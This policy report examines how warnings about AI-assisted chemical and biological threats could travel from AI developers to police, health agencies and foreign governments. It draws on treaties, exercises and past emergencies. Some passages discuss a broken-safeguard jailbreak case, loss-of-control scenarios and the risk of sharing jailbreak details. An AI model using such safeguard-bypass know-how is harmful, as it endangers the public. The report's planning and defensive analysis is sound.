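The warning could stall in several places in this case. The developer might not report a question about crowds. The user might have connected through a service that hides their location, in which case the FBI would alert the wrong country. The South African police might have a name but no evidence of a crime, and they might need the conversations to persuade a magistrate to authorise a search. They can formally request these under a mutual legal assistance treaty, but that often takes months. The Portuguese police would have a warning too vague to justify cancelling a festival, and nobody would have a clear duty to tell Portuguese hospitals which poison to look for.

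### Contact points for outbreaks and nuclear accidents

The World Health Organization's (WHO) *International Health Regulations (2005)* require each country to have a National Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. According to WHO's *Reporting events*, a country has 48 hours to assess a health event by asking whether its effect on public health is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread internationally, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the focal point must notify WHO within 24 hours. When WHO asks a government about a rumour, the government has 24 hours to give at least an initial reply.

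A national focal point under the International Health Regulations passes on information but doesn't run the response. The UK's is the UK Health Security Agency, whose *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* expressly excludes the management of cases and events.

The United States, home to most frontier AI developers, now has a weaker connection to this network. It left WHO in January 2026, as HHS announced in *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). It had already rejected the regulations' latest amendments, which apply to 182 of the 196 participating countries. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that, according to a senior health official, the government would rely on direct agreements with other countries and on the staff its health agencies already have in 63 of them.

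Most of the evidence on how well focal points work comes from their own staff. *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* (Packer, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) reports answers that 121 of the 196 offices gave in late 2019. Of these, 69% said they usually notified WHO within 24 to 48 hours of deciding that an event qualified, and 28% said they took 48 to 72 hours. More than a tenth had no system for being reachable at all times. Over 35% needed clearance from other ministries before notifying WHO, and 41% said a lack of authority affected how promptly they did so. The offices that didn't answer may well have been weaker.

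Faster detection doesn't necessarily lead to faster notification. In WHO's African region, the time to detect outbreaks fell between 2017 and 2019 while the time to notify WHO rose, according to *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region*. A government's AI contact that needed permission from three ministries before warning Portugal would have the same problem, however good the developer's monitoring was. Specialist knowledge matters too. *National focal points and implementation of the International Health Regulations* (Wilson, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) reports that some focal points found WHO's general guidance less useful for chemical, radiation and nuclear events.

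Governments agreed on a separate system for nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl disaster. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986, reproduced by the Centre for International Law) requires a country to notify others "forthwith" if an accident may send significant radioactivity across a border. It can do so directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which it must notify in any case. Each country names a contact point that is available at all times, and the IAEA keeps the list. More than 1,000 people from over 150 countries had registered to use the agency's secure website, according to the IAEA's *Notification and reporting*. The IAEA also runs drills to check how quickly the contact points respond.

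The convention sets no deadline in hours, and the IAEA can't force a country to admit to an accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. When the IAEA asked governments about it, none reported a release that could explain it. Later research pointed to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its nuclear plant there was responsible.

### Help under the weapons treaties

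The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and can arrange help for victims. Under Article X of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can ask for assistance if it believes someone has used chemical weapons against it, or that another state's banned activities threaten it. The OPCW's director-general forwards the request to members that have volunteered emergency help, which they should send within 12 hours. The director-general must open an investigation within 24 hours and normally finish it within 72. Ukraine asked for help under this article and has received protective equipment and training.

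The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no equivalent of the OPCW. It has no inspectors, only a small support office in Geneva. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose trade secrets and defence research. The first objection is hard to answer. Inspectors can weigh uranium or count drums of a chemical, but a laboratory can grow a pathogen from a tiny sample, destroy it before a visit and use the same equipment to make vaccines. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to build an AI system for verifying the convention. No such system appears to be in use.

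Any UN member can ask the Secretary-General to investigate an alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. The Secretary-General has no permanent inspectors, so this mechanism, which dates from the 1980s, relies on experts and laboratories nominated by governments. Syria asked for an investigation in March 2013, but disputes over access kept the team out of Damascus until August. Days after the team arrived, there was a much larger attack nearby, and within four weeks the investigators confirmed that it had involved sarin. The experts worked quickly once they had access, but in an outbreak, a five-month delay would leave them with recovered patients and very little to sample.

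Article VII of the Biological Weapons Convention commits members to help a country if the UN Security Council decides that a breach of the convention has exposed it to danger. No country has invoked the article. Any of the council's five permanent members could veto such a decision. An attack by a private individual also might not count as a breach, because the convention binds states.

### When a duty to notify begins

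The table shows what must happen before each system applies, and whether it would apply to Case 1 while the user is still only asking questions.

| System | What must happen first | Who acts, and how quickly | Does it apply to the questions in Case 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations | An event that may become an international health emergency | The country where it occurs notifies WHO within 24 hours of assessing it | No |
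| Nuclear early-notification convention | An accident that may release significant radioactivity across a border | The country responsible notifies others "forthwith" | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article X | Use of a chemical weapon, or a threat from a state | The threatened country asks for help; the OPCW starts investigating within 24 hours | No |
| UN Secretary-General's mechanism | An alleged use of a chemical or biological weapon | Any UN member may ask for an investigation | No |
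| Biological Weapons Convention, Article VII | A Security Council decision that a breach has endangered a country | Other members help, with no fixed deadline | No |

The health regulations come closest, because they define an event as "a manifestation of disease or an occurrence that creates a potential for disease". A lawyer could argue that growing a pathogen at home is such an occurrence, but a conversation with a chatbot creates no potential for disease unless there is reason to think the user has a pathogen or toxin. Countries are also expected to consult WHO about events below the threshold. The 2024 amendments strengthened this from "may" to "should", as the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) shows. A health ministry could therefore tell WHO about a home laboratory before anyone fell ill.

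Even then, the main duty would fall on South Africa, where the laboratory was. A country that learns of a health risk abroad has to report it only if infected people, disease-carrying animals or contaminated goods have crossed a border. These rules would not require the American government to tell WHO what a developer had found.

Extending the health regulations to cover chat logs would be a poor solution. WHO can't search a house or question a suspect, and many false alarms would make it harder for its staff to notice real outbreaks. It would be better for police and AI officials to agree on their own trigger for notification, and for health officials to join once a substance had been identified.

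Under Intelligence Community Directive 191, issued in 2015, American intelligence agencies must warn intended victims, including foreigners, if they have credible and specific information about an impending killing. The directive doesn't apply to AI companies, and the word "impending" would probably exclude most of the three weeks of questions in Case 1.

### Channels between AI institutes and governments

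CAISI's predecessor and the British institute agreed in 2024 to test models together, and they have since examined several before release. This partnership would help most in Case 2, the broken safeguard, because engineers at one institute could ask the other to try a jailbreak on more models. It would help less in Case 1, since neither institute investigates people. Hersman, whose proposed fusion centre would use this link, points out that the United States and Britain know far more about these threats than most other countries. South African police might therefore struggle to find someone who could judge how serious the questions were.

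A wider group of institutes has dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have tested AI agents together and in February 2026 published areas of agreement on automated testing, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the China-based World Internet Conference. The network doesn't appear to have a public emergency number or an agreed deadline for passing on a warning, and China was not among its founding members.

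The United States and China don't appear to have announced a point of contact for AI incidents. Their officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. A closer precedent is their 2015 agreement on cybercrime, which included a hotline for resolving problems with requests for help.

The two governments would also need to agree on which incidents are serious enough to justify a call. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes Chinese guidelines for generative AI services that define four levels of incident severity. US guidance, by contrast, leaves developers to set their own levels. Each government would then have to be willing to take the other's call. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon,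 the US defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart, but China declined the call.

In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. The chair's statement from a conference held at the same time called for international crisis-management mechanisms but did not name a duty officer.

### Emergency coordination in 24 countries

In a November 2026 report, the World Internet Conference assessed how prepared 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, using public information up to 31 August. About 40% of the countries had relatively stable arrangements for responding to AI incidents and learning from them. Only seven had such arrangements for notifying other countries of risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises, and only six had them for reporting incidents. Fourteen had stable arrangements for taking part in international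 AI bodies, so governments seem to have found it easier to join these bodies than to warn each other of risks.

The 40% figure shows little about readiness for a CBRN emergency. To be included, a country needed an emergency plan that covered AI, an exercise or real incident since 2024, and some arrangement for coordination, recovery or review. A country could meet that standard by preparing for AI-assisted fraud. The cross-border measure is based on membership of computer-emergency networks, information-sharing agreements that cover AI, joint safety notices and multinational exercises. A country could have several of these even if its AI officials had never spoken to its poison control centre.

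Some countries may be better prepared than they look, because the researchers could not count secret channels and left out military uses of AI. But they chose the sample partly for how much information was available, so countries outside it may well be less prepared. The report recommends specialist contact points across borders, with agreed criteria for escalating a case and deadlines for responding. It lists biosecurity as one subject on which cooperation could begin.

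### Secrecy, export law, privacy and distrust

*Classification* could delay the warning in Case 1 if an intelligence agency recognised the account. Allied services generally don't pass on each other's secrets without permission, so the United States might need British approval before giving South Africa information that Britain had shared. A short unclassified message could give South African police the account details, the suspected toxin and how confident the specialists were.

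*Export controls* matter more in Case 2. If CAISI sent a foreign institute the model's most dangerous answers, that might count as exporting weapons-related information, even to a close ally. Sending only the wording of the jailbreak would probably avoid much of the problem, since the foreign institute could run the test itself. A licence agreed in advance for a few named institutes would be safer than asking a lawyer to decide at short notice.

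Privacy law limits who can receive the conversations. The emergency exception in the US Stored Communications Act covers disclosure to American authorities, so a developer would normally send the conversations to the FBI rather than directly to foreign police. Britain and Australia have agreements that let their police send orders straight to American companies in serious criminal cases, but South Africa has no such agreement. If the developer were Chinese, it would need its government's approval before giving foreign police any data stored in China. European law allows transfers abroad if a company can show they are necessary for important reasons of public interest.

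Distrust can make a warning useless even if it arrives in time. In March 2024 the United States warned Russia that extremists might attack a concert in Moscow. President Putin publicly dismissed such Western warnings as something like blackmail, and three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall. A Chinese official who received an American warning about a user at a Chinese university might likewise suspect an attempt to disrupt legitimate research, and sometimes the research would be legitimate.

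Rival governments also have a reason to withhold jailbreaks from each other, since any description detailed enough to test could also be used in an attack. They could start by sharing information that is less useful to an attacker, such as a warning that a particular open-weight model has lost its safeguards and is circulating widely. They could also make regular test calls, which would at least show whether the other side answers.

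If the countries had already agreed on contacts, the FBI could send its unclassified message to South Africa and Portugal on the evening the developer called. It could also ask the developer to preserve the conversations while South African prosecutors made their formal request. The South African police could start by asking local suppliers about unusual orders. Portugal's contact would tell the national poison centre which toxin to watch for, without passing on the user's name. The festival's organisers might still have to decide whether to open the gates before anyone knew whether the user was planning a poisoning or was a pharmacologist with an innocent interest in the festival.

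## What exercises and past emergencies show about coordination

The festival example assumes that each country's contact answers the phone and passes the warning on. No government appears to have measured whether naming a contact or a lead agency speeds up a response, so the evidence comes from exercises and from official reviews of real emergencies.

### Two exercises that already had lead agencies

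In May 2000 the Justice Department and FEMA ran TOPOFF 2000, an exercise that Congress had ordered to test senior officials (the name is short for "top officials"). It simulated a release of plague in Denver and a chemical attack in Portsmouth, New Hampshire. Most players did not know the details in advance, which made the exercise more realistic than an ordinary drill.

*A Plague on Your City* (2001), by Johns Hopkins University biodefence researchers Inglesby, Grossman and O'Toole, describes the Denver half of the TOPOFF exercise. Officials tried to make urgent decisions on conference calls with 50 to 100 people, and it was often unclear who had the final say. They also couldn't agree on the number of victims. By the last day, some reports gave 3,700 cases and 950 deaths, while others gave more than 4,000 cases and over 2,000 deaths.

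The government's own review found that the many command posts, liaison officers and response teams had made coordination harder. Adding a contact office and a liaison at every AI developer could do the same. If 80 people are already on a call, adding a liaison helps only if it lets others leave.

Nineteen years later, HHS ran Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises that ended with a four-day simulation in August 2019. Nineteen federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals took part. In the scenario, travellers brought a new influenza virus from China, and it was forecast to make 110 million Americans ill and kill 586,000.

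HHS was formally the lead agency. According to its after-action report, participants were still unsure which federal agency was responsible for what, and HHS lacked the legal authority and money to lead a response on that scale. States had trouble requesting supplies because they had no standard procedure that everyone understood.

Both exercises are better at revealing problems than at showing that a response would work. If officials can't work out who is in charge during a drill, they are unlikely to find it easier in a real emergency. A smooth exercise would be less informative, because the organisers choose the problem and the players know that nobody will be hurt. Neither exercise can show how often a real response would go wrong, or how much time clearer leadership would save.

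Exercises and past emergencies suggest that naming a lead agency is not enough. In Crimson Contagion, HHS was the designated lead but lacked both the money and a working procedure for requests.

### The anthrax letters of 2001

In autumn 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax to journalists and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI led the criminal investigation, while the CDC and local health departments tried to find out who had been exposed.

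The FBI sent the powder from one Senate letter to an Army laboratory. Investigators needed to preserve the envelope as evidence and keep some details from the public, while doctors needed to know as soon as possible how easily the powder spread through the air. Health officials later complained that the laboratory's findings had reached them too slowly.

Staff in the Senate building began taking antibiotics on 15 October, the day an aide opened the letter. The Washington postal centre that had sorted it stayed open until 21 October, because health officials thought a sealed letter posed little danger to the people handling it. Two of the centre's workers died. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the health agencies had underestimated the risk. It advised officials who are uncertain about such a risk to choose the action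 least likely to cause harm.

A single lead agency might not have saved the two workers, because the Postal Service did consult the health experts, and they were wrong. Faster news from the Army laboratory might have changed the experts' minds, so the case supports sharing technical findings quickly more strongly than it supports putting one agency in charge.

The FBI also depended on help from Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at the Army laboratory whom it later came to suspect. It eventually concluded that he had sent the letters, but he died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A scientific review in 2011 found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. An AI developer is a much less sinister adviser, but it may also have something to hide. Investigators should have somebody outside the company check its account of what a model told a suspect.

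### The change of lead agency in 2020

HHS led the federal response to COVID-19 at first, as planned. One of its first jobs was to receive Americans evacuated from Wuhan at a military base in California. GAO found in 2021 that several HHS agencies had disagreed about which of them was in charge there, and that the resulting safety lapses put evacuees, staff and nearby communities at risk.

This is probably the clearest evidence that uncertainty about who is in charge can cause harm. It also supports naming a person or a small office as the lead, since all the agencies involved belonged to the department that was supposed to lead.

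On 19 March 2020, six days after President Trump declared a nationwide emergency, the White House put FEMA in charge of the response, with HHS in support. FEMA had far more experience than HHS in moving supplies around the country, but its staff had to take over a health emergency already under way. The Homeland Security inspector general later found that the data in FEMA's system for tracking supply requests were unreliable. By September, some of the supply work was moving back to HHS, and GAO was urging the two agencies to write down who would do what.

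Nobody can say whether the transfer of the lead from HHS helped, because cases were rising steeply at the time, states were competing for masks and ventilators, and there is no comparison case in which HHS kept it. Reviewers can only identify particular failures and trace their causes. In January 2022 GAO added HHS's leadership of public health emergencies to its list of high-risk government programmes, citing problems that went back more than a decade, including unclear roles.

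For an AI-related attack, the transfer is a further reason to agree beforehand on when the lead would change.

### Exercises with AI in the scenario

No published exercise appears to have included both frontier AI developers and the people who would respond to a CBRN attack, such as FBI weapons specialists, poison centres and hospital doctors.

One of the best documented exercises took place at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey et al., 2025) describes how the Nuclear Threat Initiative took 14 senior figures through a fictional pandemic in three stages. In the scenario, an extremist group posing as a biotechnology start-up used AI design tools to engineer a virus that eventually killed more than 60 million people. The participants included two people from a DNA supplier and the head of a German military microbiology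 institute, but nobody from a frontier AI developer.

By the final stage, the players were acting as members of an international commission recommending ways to prevent another attack. They most favoured managed access, which means checking who users are before giving them the most powerful biological tools. Severance and colleagues also found a need for an official international forum where governments could coordinate on these risks. The exercise did not test whether a warning could get from a company to a hospital.

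RAND has run a larger series of exercises, which it describes as simulated meetings of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the President on national security. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, report on ten exercises with 119 officials, analysts and other experts. In their scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to make similar weapons.

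The participants' advice depended on a few judgements, including whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. They ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the greatest need. This ranking is useful for setting budgets, but cabinet members in an exercise get their facts from the organisers, while in a real emergency someone would first have to obtain them from a company.

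The exercises that did include AI developers were about cyberattacks. In June 2024 CISA held a four-hour exercise at a Microsoft office in Virginia with more than 50 experts from government and industry. Participating companies included OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes a second exercise, which tested a draft playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents. The same format would suit a toxin case, with a poison centre and the FBI in place of some of the software companies.

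Developers also rehearse privately. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company holds exercises on "a range of potential scenarios", according to *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), an Axios story reprinted by Ya Libnan. But the industry planning described in the story concentrates on the political reaction to a disaster, most likely a cyberattack, and on educating members of Congress. A company could prepare for that and still have nobody available to answer a doctor's questions overnight.

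The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). It tested contact between officials and a developer under real conditions, but didn't involve hospitals or police.

### Working out what a government must be able to do

Governments usually plan by ranking risks by likelihood and impact. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that this works badly for AI because experts' forecasts differ widely. It cites Britain, where an influenza pandemic topped the risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate a virus that people without symptoms could spread. It proposes that governments identify the abilities they would need across many different scenarios, without first deciding which scenario is likely.

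The method has four steps:

1. *Collect varied scenarios.* The researchers use four classes of threat: loss of control over an AI system, concentration of power, AI with biology, and AI with cyberattacks. They pick three two-way distinctions for each. For biology, these are whether somebody intends the harm, whether the user has authority to use the system that way, and whether access to it is concentrated or widespread. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations to fill with scenarios.
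2. *List capabilities.* Each one combines an action with a target, such as containing a model that is already in use. The full list has 65.
3. *Rate every capability in every scenario.* Raters answer yes or no to whether the scenario calls for it, whether a competent government could provide it without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.
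4. *Apply a decision rule.* Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability gets credit for each scenario in which it is at least partly effective and its side effects are not severe.

As an invented example, suppose that withdrawing a model would help in six of the eight biology scenarios but do severe damage in two of those six. Only the other four would count towards its no-regret score, which would be 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5. A government that cared only about stopping the attack could apply a different rule to the same ratings.

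Mengesha and colleagues have so far rated 13 of the 65 capabilities themselves, each at most twice. Mobilising institutions and taking joint international action came at or near the top under nearly every ranking rule. But they judged that mobilising institutions could decisively change the outcome in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a model already in use.

That fits the anthrax case, where better coordination would have helped, but less than a correct judgement about sealed letters. The match is suggestive at best, because the percentages are a small team's opinions about hypothetical events, and the researchers treat the rankings as tentative.

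Improvising a response also looked easier for biological threats than for some others, because health agencies and laboratories already exist. The paper puts the gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could provide without preparation at 38% for biology and 62% for loss of control. None of the four classes covers chemical, radiological or nuclear attacks, so planners would have to write those scenarios before using the method for a full CBRN plan.

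Mengesha and colleagues recommend assigning a lead institution to each type of crisis in advance and checking which working relationships with AI companies and foreign regulators already exist. Both steps require few resources. However, Mengesha and colleagues assume a generally competent government in their ratings and leave others to check what any particular country has in place.

### The agencies a plan would rely on in 2026

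Several of the American agencies that would respond have lost people since early 2025, and some are now hiring again.

About 30 people worked on biosecurity at the White House at the end of the Biden administration, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*. The Trump administration cut that team, and at times nobody at the White House worked exclusively on biosecurity. The administration also closed the White House pandemic office, then reopened it in spring 2026 after an Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A White House official said the administration's commitment to addressing AI and biological risks was "clear and ongoing", but did not answer questions about staffing.

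The Jerusalem Post reported that the administration broke up some of the Homeland Security units that dealt with biological threats. The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office was still active in 2025. DHS's *CWMD 2025 Statistics* lists 1,020 operations, exercises and other engagements that year, round-the-clock air monitoring for biological agents in 32 metropolitan areas, and training with real threat materials for more than 3,000 responders. It does not include the number of staff the office had lost or replaced. Homeland Security's science directorate now plans "large investments" in detecting biological threats and new posts to lead the work, according to Wilkinson's *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (2026).

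FEMA lost more than 20% of its workforce under the previous homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem. Her successor, Markwayne Mullin, began reversing the cuts in spring 2026 and brought back several senior officials (Cohen, 2026, *FEMA reinstates whistleblowers as Trump administration reverses Noem's policies*). CISA lost about a third of its staff, but has added more than 200 people and expects to add over 400 more. In September, about 250 prospective employees were waiting for security clearances (IBTimes UK, *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*).

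CAISI's problem is more a lack of money and influence than a sudden loss of staff. Transformer reports that many people think it has some of the best technical staff in Washington, but in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models.

Even after filling their vacancies, these agencies should expect their contact lists to be wrong until somebody checks them.

### Arranging capacity beforehand

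A good contact at a hospital or laboratory is of little use if the facility can't take on more work. *Deterrence by Resilience*, published in August 2026 by Harvard's Belfer Center, calls for a "warm start", in which the government arranges extra capacity before a biological emergency.

The Belfer Center proposes a National Strategic Bio Readiness Reserve, in which companies would agree in advance to provide laboratories, computing power and manufacturing. The reserve is modelled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, through which airlines commit to providing the military with aircraft in a crisis. Major hospitals would keep clinical trial teams and contracts ready, so that doctors could test treatments without months of paperwork. The Belfer Center also recommends field teams for biological emergencies that are linked to national AI systems for analysing outbreaks, as well as regular exercises.

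These measures would help most in an outbreak lasting weeks or months, and less in Case 3, where the eleven patients' doctors need one fact within hours. Signing the contracts early still makes sense, and AI developers could join the reserve by agreeing beforehand to provide engineers and computing time.

The Belfer Center's proposal that Homeland Security, the Defense Department and HHS share responsibility for protecting the biotechnology industry could also add to the confusion over who leads. This is a peacetime job and need not affect who commands a response. But the evacuation from Wuhan went wrong even with only one department involved, and a biotechnology company would need to know which of the three to call first.

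### How to tell whether an arrangement works

Counting an agency's exercises is a poor way to judge whether a warning would get through. The National Academies recommended continued exercises on chemical terrorism to practise communication and resource sharing, and organisers could time both. The time limits below are illustrative, and officials should set their own before the first test.

| What to test | How to measure it | What would count as failure |
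|---|---|---|
| Reaching a decision-maker | Time from a developer's first call to someone who can order action | More than one hour |
| Answering at night | Unannounced calls at weekends and on holidays | Neither the main desk nor its backup answers within 15 minutes |
| Helping patients | Time from a developer finding a toxin's name to the treating doctors having it | More than one hour |
| Agreeing on the lead | Ask each agency separately who leads the investigation, the medical response and the work on the model | Two agencies give different answers for the same task |
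| Keeping contacts current | Ring every number on the list each quarter | More than one in twenty is wrong |
| Protecting innocent users | Send invented reports about harmless research | Police receive a name before a specialist has reviewed the report |
| Following up | Share of reports whose outcome the developer learns within 30 days | Less than 90% |

Asking which agency leads takes almost no effort and would probably have exposed the confusion in Crimson Contagion without a four-day exercise. The invented reports about harmless research balance the speed tests, in which an office could otherwise score well by forwarding everything to the police at once.

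A few successful calls prove very little. Suppose a desk misses one call in ten. It would still have about a 28% chance of answering twelve monthly test calls in a row:

0.9¹² ≈ 0.28

With weekly calls, the chance of getting through a year without a miss falls below 1%:

0.9⁵² ≈ 0.004

Testers would need to make about 150 calls without a failure to be reasonably confident that a desk misses no more than one call in fifty. Running that many tests is practical for a phone line but not for a full exercise with hospitals, so agencies should test the easy steps often and the whole chain perhaps twice a year. An outside auditor such as GAO should choose the dates and publish the results, because an agency that writes its own after-action report has a reason to play down its failures.

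Regular tests could also provide the comparison group that real emergencies lack. When the government opens a contact office, it could connect half of the developers immediately and the rest six months later, while keeping the existing emergency routes open to all of them. Testers would give both groups the same invented cases. If developers with the new contact reached a decision-maker no sooner than those without it, the office would have failed, even if it had answered many calls. RAND-style exercises could make a similar comparison by giving only half of the groups a named lead.
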